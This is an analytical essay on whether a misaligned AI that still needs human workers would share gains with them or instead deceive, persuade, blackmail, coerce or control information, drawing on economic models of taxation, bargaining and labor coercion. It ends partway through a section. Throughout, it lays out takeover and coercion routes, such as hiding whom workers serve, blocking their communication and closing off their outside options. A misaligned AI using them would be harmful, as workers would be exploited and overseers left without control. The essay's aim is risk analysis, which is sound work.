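# Could a misaligned AI manipulate or coerce the people it needs instead of sharing prosperity with them?

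## Why an AI that needs people might treat them well

AI runs on chips in data centers, and people make the chips, supply the electricity and fix what breaks. Many researchers worry that a future system could be misaligned, pursuing goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject, and that it might try to take control away from them. One old reply is that such a system could not do people much harm without harming itself, at least at first, because it would need human work, or at least human consent, to keep running and growing. People who are sick and hungry work less well, so the AI would have a selfish reason to keep them healthy and prosperous. In this report, the "protective link" means this supposed connection between the AI's need for people and their prosperity.

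An AI that needs people has reason to treat them well only if that is the best way to get work out of them. It might instead deceive workers about whom they serve, persuade them, blackmail them, threaten them with force, or control what they can learn. If a misaligned AI could get the work it needs by these means for as long as it needs it, it could withhold shared gains, meaning real benefits such as wages, goods, health and security given to people in return for their work. People would then be unprotected even while the AI still depended on them. This problem could arise earlier than the more familiar one, in which an AI stops needing people and then disposes of them.

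### What AI still needs from people

An AI needs people to supply its electricity and replace its chips. Data centers draw power from a grid whose plants are run by people, and those plants have many parts that break and that other people have to manufacture. Jeffrey Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, a research group that studies where AI is heading, estimates that a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large AI systems, lasts about five to seven years. Making a new one requires one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, which spans the world and has a few key firms at each step.

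Engineers at those firms carry much of their knowledge in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organizations have found it hard to copy. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate between the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might well need decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a particular machine working properly. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this know-how because automating it would be profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could relearn the rest by reading and by trial and error. Lee also points to jobs that have to be done in many scattered places, such as working at a mine in Chile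 or climbing a telephone pole to replace a cable. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over such jobs, but Lee expects this to take far longer than she does.

The two forecasters are arguing about a milestone that Cotra (2026) proposed in *Self-sufficient AI* to replace vaguer talk of "general" intelligence. A self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that sustain them, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human died tomorrow. To keep running, it would have to repair and eventually replace its own hardware. To grow, it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and put up buildings to house them. The definition depends on what people have handed over as well as on what AI can do. An AI that can run a power plant is still dependent if people run the plants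 themselves, as they do now. The two forecasters' guesses about when that will change are decades apart.

In the debate, Cotra describes a stage before AI becomes fully self-sufficient, when it has all the knowledge but lacks hands. People would wear cameras and earpieces and do as it told them. Lee agrees that this would be possible well before robots can do everything people do, "if you had willing human bodies," but he doubts that people would put up with it and hopes they wouldn't. Cotra finds it plausible that AIs could take over the world and keep firm control of it while still relying on people for key physical tasks. She adds that they could reach self-sufficiency partly by manipulating or coercing some people into building the infrastructure, perhaps in secret.

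### Killing everyone as a form of suicide

Heninger's post is the clearest statement of how an AI's dependence on people might keep it from killing them. He argues against a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, in which losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks like everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. Heninger points out that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone died, nobody would maintain the power grid or replace the GPUs, and the AI would stop running too.

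Heninger grants that an AI might work out how to run everything by itself, but it could not be confident of this without trying. If it killed everybody first, its future would depend on skills it had never used. Robots with good hands would help but would not guarantee success, since most people have good hands and still find these skills hard to learn. The AI also could not easily practice beforehand, because people are much more likely to notice an AI making semiconductors or running its own grid than an AI lying about its goals. If an AI doesn't care whether it survives, Heninger thinks it probably lacks long-term goals, which removes much of the usual reason to expect it to seize power. But he leaves open that an AI might destroy itself along with everyone else, as some human murderers do.

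One objection is that the AI might enslave or perfectly persuade the people with the relevant skills until it had acquired those skills itself. Heninger concedes that it could if it got all of them to cooperate, but replies, without elaborating, that getting everyone's cooperation seems significantly harder than persuading a smaller, selected group, or one less spread out across countries and perhaps ideologies.

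This reply is partly right. A plotter who needs ten accomplices can look for the ten most gullible people, whereas an AI that needs the world's lithography engineers can't select them for gullibility. But the reply assumes that the AI must win each person's cooperation separately, and most workplaces don't run that way. People routinely cooperate with organizations whose ultimate purposes they have never looked into. An AI that controlled the instructions from head office might get thousands of people to cooperate without persuading any of them of anything.

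A reader of the post complained that Heninger had made no effort to think from the AI's side, and that he overstated its difficulties by missing obvious partial remedies. The comment lists none, but readers of the copy on the web forum LessWrong, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, suggested several ("TAI" is transformative AI). An AI able to kill everyone in an instant would presumably have secured its independence first, in which case Heninger has shown only that the massacre would be delayed, not that it would never happen. Or the AI might use implants to enslave a fraction of today's population and make them do the jobs it cares about. Another reader replied that, for a greedy AI, the path to self-sufficiency that would take the fewest resources and the least time would involve keeping some humans around, possibly for generations. That is consistent with everything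 Heninger says about dependence, but it isn't reassuring. Readers also described a reckless and not very capable AI that wrecks the power supply and communications, and discovers only when it needs maintenance that nobody is left to do it. Dependence would not restrain this AI, because it would not know it was dependent until too late.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, and his team asked what an AI would need in order to wipe out humanity. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he lists four requirements. The AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and carry on without people to support it. So even an AI that wiped out humanity would first need people's help.

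### Alive, at work and well off

If Heninger is right, the AI has a reason not to kill the people it needs, such as an engineer who keeps the turbines running at a power plant that supplies a data center. But that doesn't mean these people will be at work or live well.

If the AI expects to need a turbine operator only when something goes wrong, it has a reason to keep her alive but not to keep her working. She could spend ten years in a guarded dormitory, slowly forgetting her trade. If it needs the turbines running every day, she has to be fed, rested, trained and reasonably healthy, or she will make mistakes. None of this obviously requires that anyone pay her or let her resign. She might work carefully because she is afraid of what will happen to her son if she doesn't, or cheerfully for an employer that, unknown to her, does not exist. In either case she would survive and be productive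 without living well. The AI's need for her work protects her welfare only if treating her well is the most efficient way to get good work from her.

An AI that needs an engineer doesn't need a particular one if someone else can cover her shift, and it has even less need for retired people, such as her father.

Writers have tended not to distinguish between people's survival, productivity and welfare. Samuel Butler did not in *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, The Press. He wrote that machines rely on people to feed them, repair them and bring their young into the world, so they will treat people kindly, much as people treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep. He added that mankind would probably be better off tamed than wild. Butler does not seem to have found this consoling, even in jest, since the letter ends by calling for the destruction of every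 machine. The comparison with horses has also aged badly, because whatever kindness horses received depended on their work. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AI, report that Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 but fewer than two million by 1924, after the internal combustion engine had replaced many of them.

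In 2012, while that survey was in preparation, one of its authors asked LessWrong readers for arguments that AIs will need humans and will therefore preserve them. The survey's draft section on this was nearly empty. The request was for arguments that destroying humanity would mean losing something irreplaceable, rather than arguments that AIs would profit from trading with people. One reader proposed that a superintelligence would keep people as objects of study, to help it predict aliens it might someday meet. Another answered that this protects neither the quality nor the length of the lives under study, and if anything suggests short and poor ones, like most lives in history. Someone passed on a remark by the novelist Vernor Vinge that machines might keep people as a backup, like the engineer in the dormitory, because people could build machines again if all the existing ones were lost.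 One reader noted in passing that an AI's needing humans is not the same as a good outcome, citing a malign superintelligence in one of Vinge's novels that also needs intelligent creatures.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, compares people to bees. Humans need pollination, so they have an incentive to improve the welfare of bees, and an advanced AI might likewise find people worth nurturing. But beekeepers have few other options because they can't blackmail bees or lie to them, whereas an AI might be able to do both to people.

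### Other ways to get an engineer's work

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky lists several ways AIs might recruit human allies, including manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, and genuine promises of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. He has in mind a limited number of helpers who would rent servers and property where the AIs could operate safe from shutdown. Keeping a whole industry at work is a larger job, but AIs could use the same methods, and what the engineers end up with would depend on which ones they used.

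Pay is the clearest example of shared gains. A worker who runs turbines for the AI might get a salary, medical care, and a safe town to live in. A promise to treat her well later also shares gains if the AI keeps it, but she has no way to enforce that promise once the AI no longer needs her.

Persuasion changes what a worker believes or chooses through argument or appeal, honest or not. The AI may point to real benefits, or it may convince her that the work is a duty and that asking for more money would be shabby.

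Deception gives her a false belief about, for instance, who is asking for the electricity or what it is for. The work order looks as if it came from the plant's owners. Deception is hard to classify because she may still receive her usual salary for the work, but the AI need not have added anything to what she had before, and the work may serve a purpose that will ruin her. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a commercial variant, in which AIs much smarter than people respect their property rights but trick them into a series of trades that leave them with almost nothing.

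In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026) imagines a middling AI that decides to have people build power plants, manufacture chips and dig up rare earths for it, while they believe that the whole thing was their own idea and that the AI is serving them. He remarks that people are already doing all this. The people now building data centers do get paid, but the story shows how little an AI might have to change about what people already do. In a darker continuation, the AI stays helpful for a century, until people can no longer live without it, and then switches everything off. Stock does not himself expect doom.

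Pay makes accepting the work better for the engineer, while coercion makes refusing it worse. Economists call what she would have after saying no her outside option, and coercion makes it look bad enough that she accepts. Blackmail does this by threatening to reveal something damaging about her, and force does it through confinement or violence, or the threat of them. Neither gives her a share of the gains, although somebody still has to keep her healthy enough to do her job.

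Controlling information differs from the other methods because it acts on many people at once. It means deciding what they can learn, what they can say to each other, and what each knows about what the others know. By itself, it does not get the turbines running. But the engineer might refuse to work if she knew that the night shift would refuse too, and an AI that controlled the plant's messages could keep her from finding out, again without sharing any prosperity with her.

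An AI could combine sharing, coercion and deception, as human employers and governments have, and opinions differ on which it would rely on most. One view is that an AI that depends on people would have to share its gains, because it would benefit from what they produce and would hurt itself by taking too much. Another is that force and threats can replace payment wherever workers' alternatives are bad enough. A third is that the AI may not need to share or threaten, because people who are mistaken about whom they are working for will keep working, and the gains can go elsewhere.

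## The case that a dependent AI would have to share its gains

An AI that took everything its workers produced this year would have less to take next year, because the workers would have little reason to keep doing jobs such as repairing turbines. So an AI that expects to rely on human work for a long time has a reason to leave people part of what they make. This holds even if the AI neither cares about people nor fears them, as long as it wants a lot of what they produce and plans ahead.

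### Buying zinc or stealing it

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson models this reasoning. He imagines a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that gives no weight to human welfare. It wants zinc to make paperclips, but people own the zinc, so it must either buy it or steal it. Thompson argues that even a superintelligence could want zinc that people had produced, because its own thinking would have more valuable uses than routine production. He then weakens people's position in steps to see how weak it must become before the AI takes everything.

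In the mildest setting, governments can still punish the AI, for example by fining it, capping its electricity or computing power, or cutting off its internet access. The AI does best if it steals and gets away with it, less well if it trades, and worst if it steals and people punish it. So it trades whenever it expects punishment. But punishing the AI also harms people, so they will do it only if it harms them less than letting the theft go. Thompson accepts that people might sensibly put up with some theft by AIs, as societies put up with some crime.

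He also claims that the threat of sanctions could work on a moderately powerful AI that wants human labor or political power instead of zinc, and on one that uses force, fraud or blackmail. If that were true, the law would deter most of the alternatives to paying people. The claim is plausible for open force. It is weaker for fraud, because the model assumes that people see what the AI has done before they decide whether to punish it, and successful fraud goes unnoticed. Blackmail has a related problem, since often only the victim can report it, and reporting it risks the exposure the victim is trying to avoid.

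Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but that equally strong AIs rule the neighboring territories. People can't resist the local AI, but they can move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. If the AI takes everything, it gets a lot of zinc once and much less afterward, because people leave. If it takes little enough that moving isn't worth the trouble, its income doesn't fall. Thompson calls this a "market for theft", in which people lose zinc every year but competition limits how much. Such competition would probably protect a programmer with a laptop better than the staff of a chip plant, because they can't move the plant.

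### A ruler with a stake in the harvest

If the AIs collude, or one of them is much stronger than the others, people have nowhere else to go. Thompson applies the economist Mancur Olson's idea of an encompassing interest to this third setting. A ruler with an encompassing interest has a stake in the output of everyone it rules, which gives it a reason to limit what it takes. For example, a bandit who plans to rob the same village every autumn leaves the seed corn, while one who is only passing through has no reason to.

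Whether the AI behaves like the second bandit depends on three amounts and on its patience. S is what it gets in the first year if it seizes everything. In each later year it gets a smaller amount, s, because people have lost the means or the will to produce much. T is what it gets every year if it takes only a part, which Thompson calls taxing, and leaves people enough to keep producing. Patience, d, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the AI values a unit next year relative to a unit now. If d is 0.9, a unit next year is worth 0.9 of a unit now, and a unit the year after is worth 0.81.

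A steady tax is then worth T + dT + d²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − d). Stealing is worth S at once and s in every later year, which adds up to S + ds/(1 − d). The AI does at least as well by taxing if

T/(1 − d) ≥ S + ds/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives T ≥ S − dS + ds, which rearranges to

d(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose S is 100, T is 60 and s is 20. The condition becomes 80d ≥ 40, so the AI taxes if d is at least 0.5. If it stole instead, it would gain 40 this year and lose 40 every year after, which only a very impatient AI would want. At d = 0.9, taxing is worth 600 to it and stealing is worth 280.

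Thompson expects a superintelligence to pass this test easily. Unlike people, an AI with backup copies has no natural lifespan, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future and it should give the future a lot of weight.

This is a good reason to expect the AI to be patient about paperclips, but a weaker reason to expect patience about human zinc, which it may not need for long. If the AI values next year at 0.95 of this year, but sees an even chance each year that it will become self-sufficient and stop needing people, then next year's tax is worth only 0.475 of this year's to it. That is below 0.5, so it takes everything now, unless robbing people would also delay the machines that will replace them. If the yearly chance of self-sufficiency were one in ten, the figure would be about 0.86 and it would go on taxing. Whether Thompson's monopolist is a safe ruler therefore depends heavily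 on when AI will become self-sufficient, and forecasts of that differ by decades.

Thompson thinks the monopolist may have an incentive not only to hold back but also to nurture people while it needs them. If it takes 60 of every 100 units that people produce, then a clinic that raises output by 100 brings it 60, so it gains if the clinic costs less than that. It might even limit its own power, for example by committing to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, because people produce more when they trust they will keep something. This is the most attractive form of the protective link, but by the same arithmetic the AI has no reason to build a clinic for people who have retired.

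### What people would keep

Thompson concedes that once sanctions and exit are gone, the AI never trades, however patient it is, because taxing brings in more than trading every year. He also describes taxation in the model as a kind of theft that gives people nothing in return. If the 100 units in the example are everything people made, they keep 40, which were already theirs.

People keep 40 only because that is the amount that maximizes the AI's take. T depends on how hard people will work for how little, so an AI that can keep them working for less can raise it. Suppose that blackmail, or a convincing story about a national emergency, lets the AI take 80 units a year instead of 60 while people produce as much as before. The condition for taxing becomes 80d ≥ 20, so even an AI with d as low as 0.25 would tax rather than steal. People are now safer from total confiscation but have half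 as much to live on. The result that most interests Thompson, that the AI refrains from taking everything, therefore can't be evidence that people will prosper, because it gets stronger as the AI gets better at manipulation and coercion.

In his conclusion, Thompson treats slavery as a case of encompassing interest. An enslaving AI would own what people produced without paying the market price for it, making it a "rational slave-owner" rather than a rational autocrat. It would provide food, healthcare and education only as far as these maximized what it could extract over the long run, and avoid torture only as far as torture reduced output. Thompson says this protects people from gratuitous cruelty. In the model it does, but it doesn't protect them from cruelty that raises output. The model doesn't settle whether threats and punishment do raise people's output, especially in skilled work.

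His main conclusion is modest. The worst outcome, in which the AI takes everything, occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. This is a serious reply to the view that a powerful, misaligned AI must ravage whatever it can reach. But many arrangements fall between taking everything and sharing prosperity, and the model allows most of them.

### Paying for zinc before it exists

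In the fourth setting, which looks the bleakest, the AI has no long-term stake in anyone because it gets only one chance to take what people have, perhaps because many AIs have insecure claims to the same zinc. Thompson adapts economist Peter Leeson's model of bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People expect a raid, so they produce only enough zinc for themselves, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing. The AI can then go elsewhere or pay people in advance to produce more.

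Whether the AI pays people in advance depends on how much it values zinc that will arrive later. If trade is worth 60 to it and ignoring people is worth 45, it pays in advance as long as it values later delivery at least three quarters as much as immediate delivery. Otherwise it leaves people alone, and they live at subsistence.

Thompson's payoffs contradict his claim that human welfare gets worse with each setting. A patient AI in the fourth setting trades, which gives people the best result in the model, whereas a patient monopolist in the third only taxes them. The results differ because Thompson gives people no choices under the monopolist, but in the fourth setting he lets them jointly withhold their work and gives the AI no way to force them to do it.

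The argument depends mostly on this second assumption. Thompson is right that an AI cannot steal zinc that has not been mined yet, but it can threaten people until they mine some, roughly as employers do in a model of coerced labor by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky. The refusal also has to be widespread. If half the miners give in because they are hungry, or because they have heard that others already have, the AI gets its zinc without paying in advance. Where people can refuse together, though, this is the best argument on the optimistic side, because the AI would have to pay them even if no government could punish it.

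### Settling instead of fighting

Matthew Barnett, of the AI startup Mechanize, expects an AI with goals unlike ours to prefer a deal with us to a fight, because war usually leaves both sides worse off than a deal would. If AIs could own property and sell their labor, a paperclip maximizer could take a job and spend its wages on paperclips. Plotting a takeover would be risky, and robbing people would weaken the legal system that AIs relied on too. AIs that expected newer models to overtake them would also have reason not to set a precedent for robbing the obsolete. Barnett still puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5%, if transformative AI arrives this century.

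The bargaining model of war, a standard tool in political science, makes the first step precise. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies it to AIs with roughly human-level power. In the model, two sides dispute resources worth 1, and the winner of a war takes whatever the war doesn't destroy. If each side is equally likely to win and war destroys 20% of the resources, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side on average. Both sides would therefore do better with any split that gives each of them more than 0.4.

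If the AI is much stronger than people, both sides could act rationally and avoid war, and nearly everyone could still be poor. If the AI would win a war 95% of the time and the war would destroy 5% of the wealth at stake, fighting is worth about 90% of that wealth to the AI, so it has no reason to let people keep more than about 10%. If it were certain to win, people could get at most the share that the war would have destroyed.

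An AI's dependence on people ought to improve this deal for people, because a war that killed the chip engineers would deprive the AI of much more than 5% of what it wanted. But this holds only if winning the war means losing the engineers. If the AI could take control of a country while the workers stayed at their posts, out of fear or because they had not noticed, it would lose little by taking over and would have to offer very little.

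### Wages and contracts

Barnett's peaceful paperclip maximizer needs a legal system that lets it keep its wages. At present an AI is its owner's property, and an owner who finds out that it is misaligned has good reason to shut it down or retrain it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that this puts people and the AI in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither attacked than if both did. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with invented payoffs. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000.

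Salib and Goldstein propose addressing this by giving AIs the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. Courts can then enforce small bargains that benefit both sides, such as a vaccine in return for some computing time. In their model, each exchange brings each side 3 units, so after 1,667 exchanges a side has gained more from trade than the 5,000 units it would get from a successful attack. A treaty not to attack would not solve the problem, because after a successful attack the loser would have no court in which to sue.

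They ignore discounting, and say that adding it would in general only increase the number of exchanges needed. This understates the problem. If each exchange is worth a fraction d of the one before it, the total can never exceed 3/(1 − d), which is at most 5,000 unless d is above 0.9994. With very frequent exchanges, d might well be that high. But if the AI expects to stop needing people soon, the total may never exceed 5,000.

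Salib and Goldstein describe an AI that, unlike Thompson's monopolist, pays people. Their reason is comparative advantage, the principle that it can make sense to hire someone who is worse at a job than you are. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of legal work, so she hires an accountant who takes an hour and charges $300. Similarly, an AI that cares only about finding prime numbers might hire people to look after its server racks, even if its robots would do the job better, and pay them in vaccine formulas. If working chips were valuable enough to it, it might pay very well.

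Salib and Goldstein accept that the lawyer would do her own taxes if hiring the accountant used up the thing she was short of. An AI that is short of chips can still gain by hiring people, because people don't run on chips. But people need energy to live and, by assumption, get less done with it than the AI would, so an AI that is short of energy would have an incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark." Salib and Goldstein also accept that the scheme fails if people run out of useful things to do. Neither problem is pressing while an AI still needs human labor to keep it running, which is the period that matters here.

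During that period, the trouble comes from a different assumption in their model, that an attack ends the game. The attacker collects 5,000 units and trade stops for good, because conflict kills the laborers. Suppose instead that an AI could take over and keep people at work. If each round of captive labor brought it 2 units, compared with 3 from free exchange, trade would overtake attack after 5,000 rounds instead of 1,667. If captives were worth as much to the AI as willing partners, trade would never overtake attack. Salib and Goldstein describe a version of this problem in reverse when they argue that AIs should have the right to sue. If people could destroy AIs freely, they write, a human's contract offers would "resemble threats much more than bargains." An AI that was free to hurt people could make the same kind of offer.

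They point out that rights would also give AIs something to lose. An AI that expects its owner to shut it down anyway has little to fear from a further penalty. This is a problem for Thompson's first setting, where sanctions work because honest trade is worth something to the AI. An AI with savings and contracts could be punished for fraud or violence, as a company can.

Salib and Goldstein cite human conflicts as evidence that trade brings peace. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less violence between the two groups today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the claim that people who profit from one another fight less, but they don't show how the parties divide the profits. A dependent AI could keep the peace while leaving very little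 to the people who work for it.

### When the parties can't make a deal stick

Barnett sees no good reason to think that the usual causes of war between rational parties, such as uncertainty about the other side's strength or an inability to make binding promises, will apply to people and AIs. Goldstein thinks both of these causes will be unusually strong.

Each side has to estimate its chances of winning a war before it can know which deals to accept. If people and AIs each believe they have a 70% chance of winning, and war would destroy 20% of the pot, each side will hold out for at least 56% of it, and no division can satisfy both. Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such disagreements. Test scores are a poor guide to how an AI would do in a war, nobody has fought a war like this, and many people may refuse to believe that an AI could be more than a docile servant.

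Lasting promises are even harder to make. AIs are likely to keep getting stronger, so they could later renegotiate any deal they accept this year on better terms. People who foresee this may prefer to fight while they can still win, and AIs that foresee that response may strike first. Some obvious compromises make the problem worse because they shift power between the two sides, which changes the next bargain. For example, an AI would give up power by agreeing to an off switch, and people would give up power by letting an AI improve itself.

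Goldstein's third concern is that a war would be hard to limit once it started. Human armies hold back partly because both sides have cities and civilians to protect. AIs may have neither, in which case people could not offer to spare anything comparable in return for the AIs' restraint.

For a worker in a power plant, the problem with promises is the most serious one, because the AI is growing stronger and needs her work less and less. Goldstein suggests slowing the growth of AI capabilities and encouraging trade so that peace is worth more to both sides. His analysis covers only AIs with roughly human-level power. He sets aside much stronger ones because they would lose little in a conflict, like a person stepping on an anthill.

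### Why governments look after their citizens

Human governments are a more concrete example of the argument. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens in large part because they need their labor, taxes and military service. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think that investment in education and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services, and they can refuse orders or step aside during a coup.

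Kulveit and colleagues draw a comparison with rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on what their citizens produce. Governments that don't need to tax people are under less pressure to listen to them, and can spend the oil money on keeping the elite and the army loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if AI comes to generate most of a country's wealth, because a government that lives on taxes from AI would have less reason to invest in its people or give them a say. Their scenario involves no single AI plotting to take over. They worry about what happens as people become less needed, but their argument also implies that people are protected for as long as they are needed.

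Tom Davidson's critical response, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that states will lose their incentive to put citizens' interests first once they no longer need citizens' labor. So even a critic agrees that ordinary people's usefulness has partly protected them. Davidson disputes that everyone would lose power. If AI does what its owners want, he expects power to concentrate among a few investors, executives and officials, and sees little reason to think they would lose it too. He grants that the argument for everyone losing power is much stronger if AI is misaligned.

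Rulers who needed soldiers and taxpayers had to worry that the soldiers would mutiny and the taxpayers would stop paying. Kulveit and colleagues stress that even collecting taxes and keeping order depend more on widespread voluntary compliance than on constant coercion. If a ruler or an AI could secure compliance in some other way, it might need people as much as ever but have much less reason to please them. Kulveit and colleagues mention several historical abuses, including confiscation and genocide, under governments that still relied on human beings. They claim that systems that depend on people eventually collapse if they fail to meet basic human needs. But meeting basic needs falls well short of sharing prosperity, and an AI that needs people for only ten or twenty years might stop needing them before any collapse occurs.

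The oil states also suggest that an AI might share its gains only with the people it needed, and only while it needed them. The rulers of these states still depend on some people, such as the officers who could overthrow them, and they take care to keep those people content. An AI that needed chip engineers and turbine operators might reward them well for the same reason, and spend nothing on anyone else.

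## The case that force and threats can replace payment

An AI could also get chip engineers to work without rewarding them by making refusal worse for them than working. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, point out that for most of human history, most work was done under force or the threat of it. They model when an employer will use force and how this affects the workers. The employers they describe are human, but the model requires only an employer that wants output, gives no weight to the worker's welfare, and can make her worse off if she walks away. A misaligned AI that needed people would probably meet the first two requirements, but it is less clear whether it could meet the third.

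### What it costs to refuse

Suppose an employer offers a turbine operator a job. If she turns it down, she gets her outside option, which is worth u to her. In an ordinary labor market, she accepts only if the job is worth at least u. A coercive employer first invests in what Acemoglu and Wolitzky call "guns," a term that also covers guards, confiscated identity papers and courts that favor the employer. If she then refuses, she suffers harm g, so refusing is worth only u − g, and the job has to be worth only that much.

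If she accepts, she chooses how hard to work. Her effort, a, is a number between 0 and 1 and equals the chance that the work succeeds. Effort lowers her well-being by c(a), and each extra bit lowers it by more than the last. The employer can't see her effort, only whether the work succeeded. She has no savings, so the employer can't fine her, but it can pay her a wage w after a success and inflict a punishment p after a failure.

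The employer has to satisfy two conditions. The first concerns effort. Working a little harder makes success more likely and failure less likely, so what she gains from it depends on the gap between the two outcomes, w + p. She stops adding effort when a little more would cost her as much as it gains her. If c′(a) is the cost of a little more effort, then

w + p = c′(a).

The second condition is that accepting must be no worse than refusing, and the employer has no reason to make it any better. She receives w with probability a, suffers p with probability 1 − a, and bears the cost of her effort either way, so

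aw − (1 − a)p − c(a) = u − g.

Replacing p with c′(a) − w and rearranging gives the wage:

w = (1 − a)c′(a) + c(a) + u − g.

For any given level of effort, each unit of force takes a unit off the wage.

### Harder work for less

A simple example, which is not in the paper and simplifies its assumptions about the cost of effort, shows what happens when the employer can also choose how much effort to induce. Let effort cost a²/2, so that a little more of it costs a. Let success be worth 0.5 to the employer, and let the operator's outside option, u, be worth nothing. The wage is then a − a²/2 − g, and the employer's average profit, before it pays for the guards, is

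a(0.5 − a + a²/2 + g).

This is highest where 0.5 + g − 2a + 1.5a² = 0. Solving for a, first without force and then with force of 0.1, gives these results:

| | No force | Force of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort (chance of success) | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Wage after a success | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Punishment after a failure | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Average pay | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Employer's profit before the cost of force | 0.07 | 0.11 |
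| Worker's welfare | 0 | −0.1 |

Under threat, the operator works harder, is paid less for each success, and is worse off by exactly the amount of force. The employer pays her only when she succeeds, so the more often she succeeds, the more it gains from a threat that lowers each payment. Lower payments, in turn, make the employer want more successes. Acemoglu and Wolitzky therefore call effort and coercion complements.

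The employer gains about 0.04 before paying the guards, while the operator loses 0.1. Part of the difference is punishment, which hurts her and benefits nobody. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that coercion always lowers the combined welfare of the two sides in their model, even though it always raises effort. If force is cheap enough, the employer makes people work so hard that their extra effort produces less value than the burden it puts on them.

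The operator's average pay rises because she succeeds more often. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think a similar effect may explain why coerced laborers often earn nearly as much as comparable free laborers. So decent salaries at an AI's power plants would not show that the AI was sharing its gains.

### Why being needed can make things worse

In this model, a coerced worker is worse off with a more productive employer, because an employer that gains more from each success wants more effort and so buys more force. This is the opposite of the protective link, according to which people should be safer the more an AI needs their work. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find for the same reason that letting employers trade coerced workers harms those workers, who end up with the employers that will use the most force on them. An AI that would stop running without its turbines would value the operator's work very highly,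 so she might be safer working for an employer that needed the turbines less.

In the model, having somewhere else to go protects the worker. If the value of that alternative, u, rises, the employer has to pay more for each success, so it settles for less effort and buys less force, g. Her welfare is u − g, so she gains from both the rise in u and the fall in g.

Her outside option also depends on what other employers do. Suppose that a free job would be worth ũ to her, that employers on average use force G, and that someone who runs away has a probability γ of ending up with another coercive employer. Her outside option is then

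u = ũ − γG/(1 − γ).

Each unit of force used elsewhere lowers u by one unit if half of all runaways end up with another coercive employer, and by nine units if nine in ten do. Thompson's rival AIs restrained one another because people could move some of their production next door, but moving helps much less if the AI next door also uses force.

Rare skills would not necessarily protect people such as lithography engineers from coercion. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that scarcity has opposing effects. When workers are scarce, what they produce is worth more, which makes coercion more attractive. But employers who hire free workers also pay more, which improves workers' outside options and makes coercion less attractive. They suggest that better outside options mattered more in western Europe after the Black Death, when serfdom declined, and that the higher value of output mattered more in eastern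 Europe, where towns were few and weak and western buyers wanted the crops. Scarcity can also discourage employers from investing in force before they know whether they will have anyone to use it on.

Chip engineers today are closer to the western serfs, because they can move to a rival firm or another industry. That makes them hard to coerce for now, but it would also give an AI planning to coerce them a reason to close off those alternatives first.

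Acemoglu and Wolitzky do not model how an employer comes to have guards or why a government lets it use them. They assume a society that permits coercion, and they say that the politics of this needs further study. For an AI without robots, getting guards may be the hardest part, since they would have to be people.

### Skills that workers would rather not have

The most encouraging result for people is that coercion discourages workers from learning skills useful mainly in their present job. Acemoglu and Wolitzky consider a worker who can invest in skills before her employer decides how much force to use. Skills that mainly make her more productive in her present job attract more coercion and leave her worse off, while skills that mainly help her elsewhere attract less. A coerced worker may even gain by sabotaging her employer's equipment. Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer this as one reason why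 forced labor has been less common in work that takes care and skill.

Lee expects chipmaking know-how to be hard to replace, and coerced workers would have reason not to acquire it. But today's engineers acquired it as free workers, so an AI that took over now would start with their expertise. It would run short later, as they retired and as new machines arrived that nobody wanted to be the expert on. If the AI expected to need people for only ten years, it might accept that.

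### The power to produce less

Thompson's monopolist leaves people part of their output because they would produce less if it took more. A small calculation, not taken from Thompson or from Acemoglu and Wolitzky, shows how much this argument depends on that drop in output.

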